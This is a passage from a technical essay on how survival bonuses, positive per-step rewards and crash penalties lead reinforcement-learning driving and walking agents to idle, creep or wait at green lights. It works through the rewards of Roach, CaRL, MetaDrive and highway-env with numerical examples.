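Discounting gives an agent a reason to run a red light and reach its goal sooner. The team addressed this concern partly by limiting red lights to ten seconds in the training simulator. Rewarding the car for standing still is another way to encourage it to wait, and Roach's reward does this too.

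How much does such pay amount to? Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's, and printed the numbers. One step lasts 0.1 seconds. The lane-centring reward is

C₁ × (−x + 0.05 × e^(0.5 − x))

where x is the distance in metres from the agent's preferred position in the lane, and C₁ is a coefficient drawn at random for each agent, up to 0.0025. The alignment reward for a car pointing straight along the lane is 0.0025 × C₂, with C₂ up to 0.025. The coefficients vary so that the simulated traffic contains different kinds of driver.

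With the highest coefficients, a perfectly placed stationary car receives 0.000206 per step for its position and 0.000063 for its heading, or about 0.00027 in total. A car driving at the speed limit reaches a waypoint worth 0.25 about every five seconds, or 50 steps, which averages 0.005 per step. It also receives the position and heading rewards, plus 0.00025 for driving at 2.5 metres per second or more, for a total of about 0.0055 per step.

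The stationary car therefore earns about 5 per cent as much as the moving one. It would have to stand still for 93 seconds to earn the reward for one waypoint, or about five minutes with average coefficients, but an episode lasts at most 40 seconds. The short episodes do not fully cap the reward for standing still, because Sisask and colleagues bootstrap at the end of each one, as the Gigaflow team does for truncated episodes.

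A stationary car earns even this small reward only if it stops very close to its preferred line. The position term turns negative once the car is about 8 centimetres from that line, so the car would lose reward in most places where it might stop. At half a metre, the highest coefficient produces a loss of 0.0011 per step, about four times the most that a stationary car can gain.

The crash penalty is also much larger than the reward for standing still. For the most cautious agents, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points and ends the drive. With gamma at 0.99, the future standing-still reward lost in the crash is worth only 0.027. Driving is better than standing still if the car crashes less than once in 386 steps, and without the standing-still reward the limit would be once in 381. If one of these agents doesn't move, the lane-keeping terms are probably not the cause.

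### Rewards learned from human drivers

A designer can also let a program learn the reward from examples. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, compares the agent's behaviour with recordings of an expert. For each step it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so training pushes the agent to behave more like the expert.

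*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two common ways to turn the discriminator's output D into a reward. Both rewards rise with D, but they differ in sign. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages the agent to prolong an episode, while log D is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end one.

The paper calls the effect of the positive version survival bias. It is the positive circuits problem with a network in place of the human trainer. The paper's example is an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R whenever the agent does what the expert would do, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that a loop of two steps contains one such action. An agent that repeats the loop forever acts like the expert only half the time, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns a discounted return of about 50.3 R, which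 is more than an expert earns by finishing a task in 69 steps or fewer.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the bias to standard methods implicitly assigning zero reward to everything after an episode ends, whatever the learned reward is before then. The paper also notes that −log(1 − D) has worked well in environments that need a survival bonus. That success may come partly from the form of the reward as well as from the quality of the imitation.

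This bias matters in driving because a trip ends on arrival and a car can almost always delay. In the opening example, the trip takes 40 seconds and the limit is 300 seconds, or 400 and 3,000 steps at ten steps per second. If the discriminator cannot tell the agent from a human, D is 0.5 and the agent earns 0.69 per step, for a total of 277 points over the trip. A car that stays parked for all 3,000 steps needs only 0.092 per step to match that total, which requires a D of about 0.09.

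A parked car could plausibly reach that figure. Human drivers spend a lot of time stopped at lights and in queues, so the recordings contain many steps in which the expert does nothing. A discriminator that receives the car's speed but not the colour of the light would have trouble distinguishing an idle car from a waiting one. This is an inference from the formula, though, and a discriminator with full information about the road might give an idle car a D close to zero.

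With discounting, the incentive to idle depends on how close the car is to its destination. At a gamma of 0.99, a car at the start of the trip would need a D of about 0.49 to gain by staying parked, so it might as well drive. One step from the destination, it gains by waiting at any D above about 0.007. It could also circle the block, driving exactly as a human would, and keep earning 0.69 per step. A discriminator that looks at one step at a time could not penalize the detour, because every step of it is good driving.

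*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* proposes a remedy similar to the compensating reward on termination discussed earlier. After the last step, the agent enters an artificial absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state too. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) writes the return from the final step as that step's reward plus the discounted sum of all later rewards in the absorbing state. If the expert's recordings end with the car reaching its destination, the agent can then learn that getting there is valuable.

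The remedy requires changing the simulator to supply the extra state. If crashes and arrivals lead to the same absorbing state, a car that crashes receives the same continuing reward as one that arrives. Separate states would let the discriminator learn that human trips end at the destination rather than in a crash.

### Avoiding stationary pay in MetaDrive

None of this is an unavoidable by-product of rewarding an agent at every step. The documentation page MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* sets out the default reward of another open-source driving simulator:

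reward = metres gained along the lane + 0.1 × speed / 80

Speed is in kilometres per hour. The agent receives 10 points for arriving and −5 for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle or object, in each case in place of that step's ordinary reward. A stationary car covers no distance and has zero speed, so it earns 0. At 40 kilometres per hour and ten steps per second, a car covers 1.11 metres per step and earns about 1.16 points.

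Over a fixed route, the speed term adds up to nearly the same amount at any speed, because a car that drives half as fast earns half as much per step for twice as many steps. Driving faster pays off only because of discounting and any time limit. The term also gives a small reward for driving in circles within the correct lanes. At top speed this would bring 0.1 per step, a discounted total of 10 points at gamma 0.99, which equals the reward for arriving.

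MetaDrive's version for recorded traffic also subtracts points for drifting off the recorded path, pointing the wrong way and steering sharply at speed. These deductions could make the total negative, which highway-env's designers wanted to avoid. By default, MetaDrive replaces any negative total with zero before it applies the penalties for crashes and leaving the road. This is meant to make training more stable, according to the documentation.

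Adding a constant, as highway-env does, and replacing negative totals with zero, as MetaDrive does, both keep the ordinary reward from falling below zero. A stationary car gets 0.67 points or more per step from highway-env's constant but nothing in MetaDrive. The drawback of MetaDrive's method is that it can give the same reward for different degrees of poor driving. A car 2 metres off the recorded path loses 0.25 points per step, so if it gains less than 0.25 metres per step, its reward is zero, the same as if it had not moved.

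### Stationary and driving income compared

The table gives the reward per step for a car that nothing hits. The self-play figures use the highest coefficients from Sisask and colleagues' training, and the imitation figures use the positive form of the reward.

| Reward and situation | Stationary car | Well-driven car | Stationary income as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env, right lane | 0.73 | 1 | 73% |
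| highway-env, left lane | 0.67 | 0.93 | 71% |
| Toromanoff and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues: at a red light | 1 | 1 (also stopped) | 100% |
| The same two rewards: green light or open road | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, open road | Speed term only | Speed term plus distance | Depends on the weights |
| Sisask and colleagues, perfectly placed in the lane | 0.00027 | 0.0055 | 5% |
| Sisask and colleagues, stationary car half a metre off its line | −0.0011 | 0.0055 | Negative |
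| Adversarial imitation, stationary car with D = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 15% |
| MetaDrive, driving at 40 km/h | 0 | 1.16 | 0% |

The crash penalty, as well as the share, affects how strongly a reward discourages driving. In highway-env's right lane, with gamma at 0.99, an agent that crashes loses 0.67 points at once and 72.6 points of future reward for standing still. That future reward makes up 99 per cent of the loss, compared with about 1 per cent for the cautious self-play agent that crashes at 10 metres per second. Removing the reward for standing still would greatly change the first agent's attitude to risk but barely affect the second's.

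## A survival bonus added on purpose in the nuPlan simulator

In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues reward their agent, CaRL, almost entirely for covering its route. They then moved the method to nuPlan, where a scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Under the same reward, a car that finishes after ten seconds can earn nothing more in the last five and loses almost nothing by crashing. They found that agents trained this way drove aggressively, seeking quick progress and taking less care to avoid collisions.

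The researchers added a survival bonus because the original reward gave the agent too little incentive to avoid failures that end an episode.

### How the bonus works

CaRL's route reward for a step is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Factors between 0 and 1 shrink it for faults such as speeding, and a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. A faultless drive adds up to 100. The nuPlan version mixes this with a constant:

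reward per step = (1 − s) × route reward + 100 × s / N

N is the number of steps in a scene, 150 at ten steps per second. The survival ratio s sets the share of the total that comes from surviving, and Jaeger and colleagues chose 0.6. Each step without a crash then adds 0.4 points, and each per cent of the route completed adds 0.4 instead of 1. The weights keep the best possible total at 100.

Without the bonus, a car that finishes its route after ten seconds and crashes immediately afterwards keeps 99 of its 100 points. With the bonus, the same car loses 50 steps of reward, worth 20 points, plus a crash penalty that the weighting has reduced to 0.4.

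The bonus also makes haste less attractive before the car arrives. Suppose a careful driver covers the route evenly in 15 seconds and never crashes, while a hasty one needs only ten seconds but sometimes crashes halfway along. Both stay within the speed limit. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

| | Careful driver | Hasty driver, no crash | Hasty driver, crash halfway | Crash rate at which haste stops paying |
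|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route reward alone | 51.9 | 63.4 | 38.9 | 47% of scenes |
| With the bonus, s = 0.6 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 31.4 | 18% of scenes |

With the route reward alone, a driver that crashes in four out of ten scenes still scores higher than the careful driver. This example is invented, but it is consistent with the aggression that Jaeger and colleagues describe, and it shows why a constant reward would make the driving less aggressive.

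A drawback of the bonus is that it weakens the penalties for faults, because they scale down only the route reward. If a constant-speed forecast shows the car hitting something within a second, its route reward halves for the rest of the scene. If this happens at the start, a full drive earns 50 points instead of 100 under the original reward, but still earns 80 with the bonus.

### Standing still, finishing and crashing

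Suppose there is no discounting and the route takes the full 15 seconds. A car that stands still throughout earns 150 × 0.4 = 60 points. A car that drives cleanly earns 100, with 40 for the route and 60 for surviving. A car that crashes halfway earns half of each, minus the small penalty, for a total of 49.6.

Driving is therefore the better choice if it succeeds often enough. If p is the chance of a clean drive and every failure is a halfway crash, the car should drive when

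100p + 49.6 × (1 − p) > 60

which holds once p exceeds about 21 per cent. The same sum for other values of s shows how much depends on that one number.

| s | Standing still | Clean full route | Crash halfway | Success rate needed for driving to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 49.0 | None |
| 0.3 | 30 | 100 | 49.3 | None |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 49.5 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 100 | 49.6 | 21% |
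| 0.8 | 80 | 100 | 49.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 49.9 | 80% |

When s is below about 0.5, a car that crashes halfway scores more than one that never moves, though most passengers would prefer the car that never moves. Setting s to 0.6 ranks standing still above the halfway crash and well below the finished trip. This order looks sensible, although Jaeger and colleagues do not give it as their reason. At 0.9, a learner would have to finish four scenes out of five before driving scored better on average than standing still.

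CaRL, however, uses a discount factor of 0.99, which makes standing still worth about 31, the halfway crash about 35 and the clean route about 52. The crash now ranks above standing still because the points it forfeits are at least 7.5 seconds ahead and count for less than half their undiscounted value. Driving earns more than standing still if the car lasts 6.3 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds without discounting. These figures exclude any reward after the scene ends. Bootstrapping at that point, as though the bonus continued forever, would raise the value of standing still to 40, putting it above the halfway crash again.

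So the bonus gives an agent less reason to park than the undiscounted figures suggest, at least if the agent can already drive for six or seven seconds. A beginner that crashes after two seconds collects about 13 undiscounted points, while a parked car collects 60. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty small partly to avoid punishing an agent early in training for setting off. Their bonus works against that aim, because a crash after two seconds also forfeits 52 points of survival bonus.

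### Why the car kept driving

One protection against idling is that the bonus continues after the car arrives. The scene runs for 15 seconds whether or not the car reaches the end of its route, and a car that has reached it still collects 0.4 points per step. The car therefore gains nothing by stopping just short of its destination, and discounting makes delay slightly worse than arriving promptly.

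The way a scene begins also helps. nuPlan starts the car at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so on a moving road the agent is already driving when it takes its first action. CaRL's hardest braking is 3.2 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, a full stop takes about three seconds and 16 metres, during which the car has to stay on the road and earns some route reward. Standing still is then something the agent would have to learn to do. In CARLA an untrained agent can idle by failing to accelerate. (Scenes in which the human was waiting presumably begin at rest, and there this protection is missing.)

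The third influence, the traffic, is harder to judge. Jaeger and colleagues train half the scenes with reactive traffic and half with log replay. *TreeIRL* (2025), which tests another driving program in nuPlan, warns that log replay can cause improbable rear collisions when the car is even slightly slower than the recorded one. It treats these collisions more as a sign of slow or unnatural driving than of danger.

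Jaeger and colleagues discuss a system by Lu and others whose reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. In reactive traffic, the best policy under that reward would be never to move. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the car learned to drive only because it was also trained to imitate humans and because replayed cars would hit it if it stood still.

CaRL's training rules weaken this pressure, however. Some collisions with replayed traffic are unavoidable, so Jaeger and colleagues ignore any collision that happens while the car is moving at less than 0.05 metres per second. A stopped car can therefore be hit from behind and go on collecting its bonus. A car that is braking or creeping above that speed is still at risk of a collision that counts, which may deter a learner that changes its policy in small steps from learning to stop.

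Nothing else ends a parked car's episode. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues stop an episode when the car has been blocked for 90 seconds. They left that rule out of nuPlan because it is hard to choose a suitable limit for a 15-second scene. The short scene caps the return from idling at 60, but it also caps the return from driving.

### Benchmark results

*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes Val14, the benchmark on which Jaeger and colleagues tested the result. Val14 has 1,118 scenes from 14 kinds of situation. Each scene gets a score from 0 to 100 for progress, distance from danger, speed and comfort. The score drops to zero for serious faults such as hitting another road user or leaving the road.

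It also drops to zero if the car covers less than 20 per cent of the distance the human covered. An agent that had learned to collect the training bonus by parking would therefore fail the test badly.

CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, which imitates human drivers and was the best earlier program that relied on learning alone, scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks one using hand-written rules, scored slightly higher than CaRL, at 92.8 and 92.1.

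The separate progress measure is better evidence about idling. CaRL passed the 20 per cent test in more than 99 per cent of scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic. Its average progress was 94 per cent of the human's with replayed traffic and 91 per cent with reactive traffic, where simulated cars regularly blocked the road. If CaRL had crept along in most scenes, those averages would have been much lower. At-fault collisions occurred in only a few per cent of scenes, far below the 79 per cent failure rate at which parking would be the better strategy.

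An agent can thus receive 60 per cent of its possible reward just for surviving and still drive at close to human pace. There is a good argument for a survival bonus in scenes of fixed length, because it gives the car a reason to keep behaving well after it arrives, and the car can't prolong the scene by delaying its arrival. It is unknown how much the bonus contributed to the scores, because Jaeger and colleagues report no sweep over s and no score for an agent trained without the bonus. They also describe the earlier aggression without measuring it. Setting s to 0.3 might have prevented the aggression equally well, without giving parking a higher undiscounted return than crashing halfway.

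### Adding good behaviour instead of multiplying by it

Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version tuned to the benchmark. The standard reward multiplies progress by factors that fall with speeding, discomfort and closeness to a collision. A parked car makes no progress, so it earns nothing for being comfortable. The tuned version instead adds these three terms to progress, using the benchmark's weights: 5 for progress, 5 for keeping clear of collisions, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

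A parked car can collect every part of the reward except the 5 parts for progress. If the terms accrue evenly over the scene, it gets 11 of 16 parts, or 69 per cent of the maximum, without counting any constant bonus. A car that crashes halfway through still gets about half the maximum, so driving earns more than parking on average only if it succeeds in more than about 38 per cent of scenes, instead of 21 per cent. Together, the three terms meant to improve the driving act as a larger survival bonus than the one the designers added on purpose.

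The survival bonus did no visible harm in nuPlan. The tuned version scored 93.9 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, and was the first purely learned program to beat PDM-Closed in both. With replayed traffic, its comfort score rose from 89 to 97 and its progress score from 94 to 96, while its collision score hardly changed. Some of the gain may not come from the reward, because Jaeger and colleagues also doubled the training data from 500 million steps to a billion.

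When Jaeger and colleagues tried the additive reward in CARLA, the agent did worse. They attribute this to a local optimum in which the car doesn't drive but still earns the full reward for speed, comfort and distance from danger. They say that in nuPlan, starting at the human driver's speed and colliding with replayed traffic helped the agent escape this optimum early in training. The role they give to collisions fits poorly with the rule that ignores collisions when the car is stopped, unless the agent was mostly hit while slowing down. The CARLA runs were preliminary and are reported without figures, but based on them, they still advise against using the additive reward except to maximise a nuPlan score.

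A test by another group suggests that the tuned agent keeps driving on unfamiliar roads too. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenes, many crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. The Val14 scores they list for CaRL are those of the tuned version, so that is probably the version they tested. In the new cities it scored 72.6 with replayed traffic and 70.3 with reactive traffic, the best of five programs in both. These scenes also last 15 seconds, so they don't show how the agent would behave on a long route from a standing start.

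CaRL covered at least 20 per cent of the human driver's distance in 91 per cent of the scenes with replayed traffic and 93 per cent of those with reactive traffic. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed did so in 67 per cent of scenes, while PlanTF and PLUTO, which learn by imitating people, did so in 52 and 53 per cent. Canevaro and colleagues also show Diffusion Planner freezing on an empty road. None of those four programs learned from a survival bonus, so a car that fails to move in a test was not necessarily rewarded for standing still.

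## Experiments in which agents stopped, waited or slowed down

CaRL kept driving in nuPlan, although a parked car would have earned 60 of the 100 available points. Other agents learned to stand still. The best-controlled experiments used simulated walking, where researchers changed the survival bonus and retrained the agents. The driving experiments are harder to interpret because their rewards combine several terms and the researchers rarely changed one at a time.

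### Walkers that stood still

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated bodies to move. Their method tries a small random change to all the numbers that define a policy, tries the opposite change, and moves the policy towards whichever scored better. One of the bodies, called Humanoid, earns 5 points for every step in which it has not fallen, on top of its reward for moving forward. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a Humanoid that stands still for a full episode earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing.

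The bonuses led the method to policies that stood still for the full thousand steps. When Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training, the method learned to walk and run. Its best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points in testing, where the bonus was counted again. At most 5,000 of those points came from the bonus, so at least 6,500 came from moving. Standing still was therefore a local optimum under the original reward, as the researchers suspected, and not the best policy.

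The method could not easily move on from standing still because early attempts at running would score lower. Suppose an agent first trying to run earns about 6.5 points per step for moving, as the best policy does, but falls after 100 steps. It would earn 650 points for moving and 500 for surviving, a total of 1,150, while standing still earns 5,000. Without the survival bonus, the same attempt would earn 650 points and standing still would earn slightly less than zero.

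The bonus also made the published scores misleading. Other researchers had counted Humanoid as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points, but a motionless figure passes the lower threshold and almost reaches the higher one. Mania and colleagues set the threshold at 6,000. They describe the effect of removing the bonus but give no table of results with and without it.

*Learning to Locomote* compares survival bonuses for a two-legged walker, with ten training runs for each bonus. A bonus of 1 did better than 0 or 5. Without a bonus the walker fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. The runs used a discount factor of 0.99, so the return from idling is 100 with a bonus of 1 and 500 with a bonus of 5, while the reward for walking stays the same.

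The two results seem to conflict, since one group had to remove the bonus and the other needed it. The groups used different learning methods, which may explain the difference. Mania and colleagues suggest that designers added the bonus for policies that choose actions partly at random, because these keep moving anyway. Their policies had no randomness, so they could stand still. Removing the bonus may also have made training less reliable on some bodies. Their method succeeded in about 70 per cent of 100 training runs on most bodies, but in only 20 per cent on a two-legged walker of the same general kind as the one in *Learning to Locomote*.

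In some runs, *Learning to Locomote* had the policy set a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller moved the joint there. One fixed set of angles was enough to hold a standing pose, and the walkers became more prone to settle for it. This experiment is more relevant to cars, which can stand still even more easily because they only have to hold the brake and have nothing to balance. The researchers got the walker to stop settling for standing by starting its early training from a much wider range of poses, and only later returning to the normal starting position. nuPlan's practice of starting cars at the human driver's speed probably helps for a similar reason.

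In both walking studies, positive pay explains the standing. The researchers changed the bonus, and the behaviour changed with it.

### Waiting at a green light

In the clearest driving case, Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach in a newer, harder version of CARLA. After about 2 million steps, or 55 hours of simulated driving, one policy kept the car stopped at a green light. They attribute this to the speed term in Roach's reward, which gives a full point per step for standing at a red light. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays stopped through the green soon starts receiving that reward again.

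A driver that never crashes has no reason to stay at a traffic light through both red and green. It earns 1 point per step on the open road, the same as at a red light, and waiting through a green light earns nothing. Waiting can be the better choice only for a driver that crashes.

Suppose the light stays green for 5 seconds and red for 20 (invented durations), and the car is at the line when it turns green. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a car that never leaves has a return of about 57. A car that drives off at 6 metres per second earns 1 point per step until it crashes, when it loses 7 points and the episode ends. Without crashes, its return would be 100. The table shows how often the driving car has to crash before waiting has the higher return, and how that changes when one part of the reward is missing.

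| Reward | Waiting is better if the car crashes more often than |
|---|---|
| Roach's reward | 1 in 148 steps |
| The same without a crash penalty | 1 in 131 steps |
| The same without pay for standing at a red light | 1 in 7 steps |

The agent waits almost entirely because it gets positive reward at red lights. Without that reward it would have almost no reason to wait, whereas removing the crash penalty barely changes the crash rate above which waiting scores higher than driving. A crash every 148 steps is one every 15 seconds, which is plausible for an agent early in training. An agent that gets only 0.8 points per step, because it wanders in its lane or misses its target speed, scores higher by waiting if it crashes more than once every 28 seconds.

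Roach's training also ends an episode after 90 seconds of standing still, but this does not deter the agent from stopping here, because at a discount factor of 0.99, a point of reward 90 seconds away is worth about a ten-thousandth of a point now.

The calculation also implies that driving off becomes the better choice once a driver improves past the limit. This fits Jaeger and colleagues' report that in many training runs the agent eventually stopped waiting at green lights, though they don't say how many.

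But some of the habit apparently remained. A fully trained policy drove at 4 metres per second, slowed to 3 as it approached a green light, and sped up to 5 once it had passed. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to catch the next red light. At 4 metres per second the car earns only 0.67 points per step, which is less than it earns by waiting at a red light. Slowing to 3 for three seconds loses about 4.3 discounted points, and catching a 20-second red light gains about 21, so slowing increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of catching the light by 20 percentage points or more.

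Ordinary caution could produce the same behaviour, since junctions are dangerous and a slower car has more time to react and loses less in a crash. The published example shows one policy at one light, and nobody retrained it without the reward for waiting, so the cause is uncertain. The early policy is better evidence that the reward was responsible, because caution doesn't explain well why a car would stand still throughout a green light.

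### Cars that hardly drove after a change in batch size

Jaeger and colleagues also enlarged the mini-batch, the set of recorded steps that PPO averages over for each small adjustment to the policy. They raised it from 256 steps to 1,024, once with Roach's reward and once with their own reward for route completion.

The trained agents were tested on 36 CARLA routes and given a driving score, which is route completion reduced for every infraction. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this score over five training runs.

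| Reward used in training | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

A driving score of 2 doesn't by itself mean that the cars stood still. Roach also scored 2 when Jaeger and colleagues only raised its learning rate, and they call that policy degenerate without saying that it stopped. With the larger mini-batch, they report that the car did not drive on many routes. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

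Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum in which the stationary car gets good rewards for position and orientation but a poor one for speed. As shown earlier, however, the position and orientation terms can only lower the reward, and a car standing in the middle of its lane on an open road earns none.

An agent early in training that sets off usually scores less than the zero it would get for standing still. For example, a car might drive at 3 metres per second and drift steadily sideways until it is 3.5 metres from the centre of its route, where the episode ends. If that takes five seconds, the car earns 25 points for speed but loses about 44 for being off centre, 12 for pointing the wrong way and 1 for leaving the route, for a total of about −32.

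Under the route-completion reward, the same clumsy drive covers 15 metres, or 1.5 per cent of a one-kilometre training route, and earns up to 1.5 points. Leaving the route ends the episode but subtracts nothing. Standing still earns zero, as before. Neither reward gives points for standing still on an open road, yet only the cars trained with Roach's reward did so. This suggests that they stood still mainly because it avoided penalties. Those penalties are mostly the small deductions for poor steering rather than the penalty for crashing.

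Positive reward may have contributed, since cars at red lights and behind other vehicles still collected up to one point per step, but the experiment did not separate those situations from the rest. Positive reward is a much better explanation for the poor results of the additive nuPlan reward in CARLA, which gives a parked car a high reward.

The reason mini-batch size matters is less clear. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps smooths the training and makes it more likely to get stuck. The larger mini-batch probably also reduced the number of adjustments. If both versions trained on 10 million steps, as seems to be the case, the number fell from about 156,000 to 39,000, and the car that had just begun to accelerate may simply have needed more training.

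Having fewer adjustments can't be the whole explanation, because the route-completion agent improved under the same conditions. It could still have hurt an agent that first had to unlearn standing still. A longer run with Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch would show whether the cars were stuck or only learning slowly.

With the smaller mini-batch of 256 steps, Roach's detailed reward beat the route completion reward by 13 points, presumably because it scores the agent's steering and speed at every step.

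### How training settles on standing still

Agents start learning to idle in much the same way whether they are collecting a survival bonus or avoiding penalties. An untrained agent picks its actions almost at random and soon drives off the road or hits something. The drives in which it happens to brake more tend to last longer or incur smaller penalties, so the learning algorithm makes braking more probable. Each small increase in braking already improves the return, so the agent doesn't need to discover parking as a strategy.

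A policy can shift from accelerating to braking quickly, even though PPO limits its steps. For example, a car might have only these two actions and start with a 50 per cent chance of each. Jaeger and colleagues set the limit so that cutting an action's probability below 0.9 times its old value in one round doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. At that rate, the chance of accelerating falls from 50 to 5 per cent in 22 rounds. With the smaller mini-batch, a round uses 1,024 recorded steps, so the drop takes about 22,500 steps out of 10 million, or 38 minutes of simulated driving.

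By then the agent is unlikely to learn what driving is like. To gain any speed, it might have to accelerate for a full second, which is ten steps in a row. If it chooses independently at each step, that happens about once in a thousand attempts when the chance of accelerating is 50 per cent, and about once in ten trillion when the chance is 5 per cent. Real agents choose a degree of throttle or brake, and their training includes a small reward for keeping actions varied, so their chance of gaining speed falls less sharply, but it still falls.

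PPO also discards its recordings after each round, so it soon loses the few good drives from the beginning. But keeping old recordings doesn't solve the problem. The walkers in *Learning to Locomote* trained with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old recordings, and they also stood still when the bonus was too large.

A stationary car also can't learn to steer, because turning the wheel has no effect on where it goes, so no steering action earns more than another. When the car does accelerate, it steers badly, leaves its lane and loses points, which makes the algorithm less likely to choose acceleration again. The cars that had learned to accelerate but not to steer were probably at this stage.

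The learner's predictions can make this worse. PPO compares each result with the return it predicted, and it learns to make these predictions from experience. If almost every early drive ends in a penalty, the predictions become too low for driving in general. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains many simulated cars together, warns of this and recommends giving agents enough positive rewards alongside the penalties, especially early in training. It also describes a way to avoid the penalty by removing a car when it collides, so that it loses only the chance to reach its goal.

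A survival bonus is a poor source of such positive rewards, because a parked car collects it for longer than one driven by an agent that is still learning. Rewards for reaching a goal or covering distance don't have this drawback.

The two causes differ more in what makes an agent start driving again. If it stands still only to avoid penalties, its return is about zero, and the first drives that earn a small positive return will lead it to drive again. If it is rewarded for standing still, a drive has to earn more than the whole idle return. At Roach's green light, a short drive with a return of 30 would be worse than waiting, which earns 57 points.

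### Slow cars on a simulated motorway

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) reported a case of creeping in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a car with PPO on a four-lane motorway in highway-env, at first rewarding it for every second in which its speed was above zero. The car learned to avoid collisions, but became "too conservative" and had no incentive to drive fast.

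They do not give the size of this reward, but it hardly matters because a slow car and a fast one received the same amount. This makes g zero in the earlier inequality, so driving faster only added risk. Requiring the car to move rules out idling but does not make creeping less attractive.

Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the old reward with 0.5 points for accelerating or driving at top speed, and they later added 0.3 points for being in the right-hand lane. A collision subtracts 1 point. Under the new reward, a slow car in the right-hand lane still earns 0.3 points per step, but a fast one earns 0.8. In a 40-step episode, the slow car collects 12 points. A fast car exceeds that total if it survives for 17 steps, even if it then crashes. Under the old reward, the fast car had to survive all 40 steps to match the slow one.

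When the researchers in the same study gave speed a large weight, the car failed in the opposite way. It accelerated constantly and soon crashed, much as the walker without a bonus fell forward. They lowered the weight to correct this. They describe all these trials only in words, without speeds or collision rates, so the study is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

Low speed alone is weak evidence that a reward encourages waiting. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Think2Drive, the CARLA system by Li and colleagues, from its published description. Their version completed only 39 per cent of its routes and had 18.1 infractions for driving too slowly, compared with 1.7 for CaRL. Yet its reward subtracts up to one point for every 7.5 metres per second between the car's speed and its target, so a stationary car on an open road with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour loses about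 0.5 points per step. A stationary car can earn a full point behind a stopped vehicle, however, so the reward may still encourage some unnecessary waiting.

But PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules and does not learn from a reward, had 7.7 such infractions in the same test. Jaeger and colleagues say this is because it drives rather slowly. Roach had 7.1, and its reward caps the target speed at 6 metres per second (about 22 kilometres per hour), while the surrounding traffic reaches 80 kilometres per hour.

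*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward for fast driving that gives a moderate bonus for correct stops, such as those at red lights, and an equal penalty for unnecessary ones. One approach the researchers tried either made the car stop too early or, with lower thresholds, let it break the rules without being penalized. Either the bonus for stopping or the penalty for violations could have caused the early stops, so this case does not show which one did.

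### Survival bonuses for cars that cannot stop

Some driving experiments report the exact size of a survival bonus but give the agent no way to earn it by stopping or slowing down. Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a physical model car, the Donkey Car, on small indoor tracks. The car earned 1 point for each step it stayed on the track and lost 10 for leaving it. The agent controlled only the steering and the car moved at a fixed speed, so each extra step of survival also took it farther along the track.

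*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following* (2024) gave a simulated student racing car a constant reward for each step it stayed between the cones. The throttle setting was also constant. The paper notes that the total reward was therefore roughly proportional to the distance covered.

Viitala and colleagues changed the reward when they let the agent control its speed. The agent then earned 1 point per step at full speed and proportionally less at lower speeds, and the penalty for leaving the track fell in the same proportion. A parked car earned nothing. Driving at any speed therefore earned more than parking, as long as the car left the track less than once in ten steps.

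Under the original reward, a parked car would have earned 1 point per step, the same as a perfect driver, with no risk of losing 10 points. Keeping that reward would have directly tested whether a survival bonus makes a real car idle. The model-car results show only that a survival bonus can work well when the car has to keep moving.

A limited search found no published driving study that varies only the survival bonus, but one may exist, since the search did not cover racing simulators or highway-env thoroughly. The closest substitute would be to repeat the walking experiment with a car that starts at rest and controls its own speed, using several bonus sizes and leaving the bonus out of the test score. Adding runs with a larger crash penalty and no bonus would show how much of the stopping comes from the bonus and how much from the penalty.

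## How stalling caused by crash penalties differs

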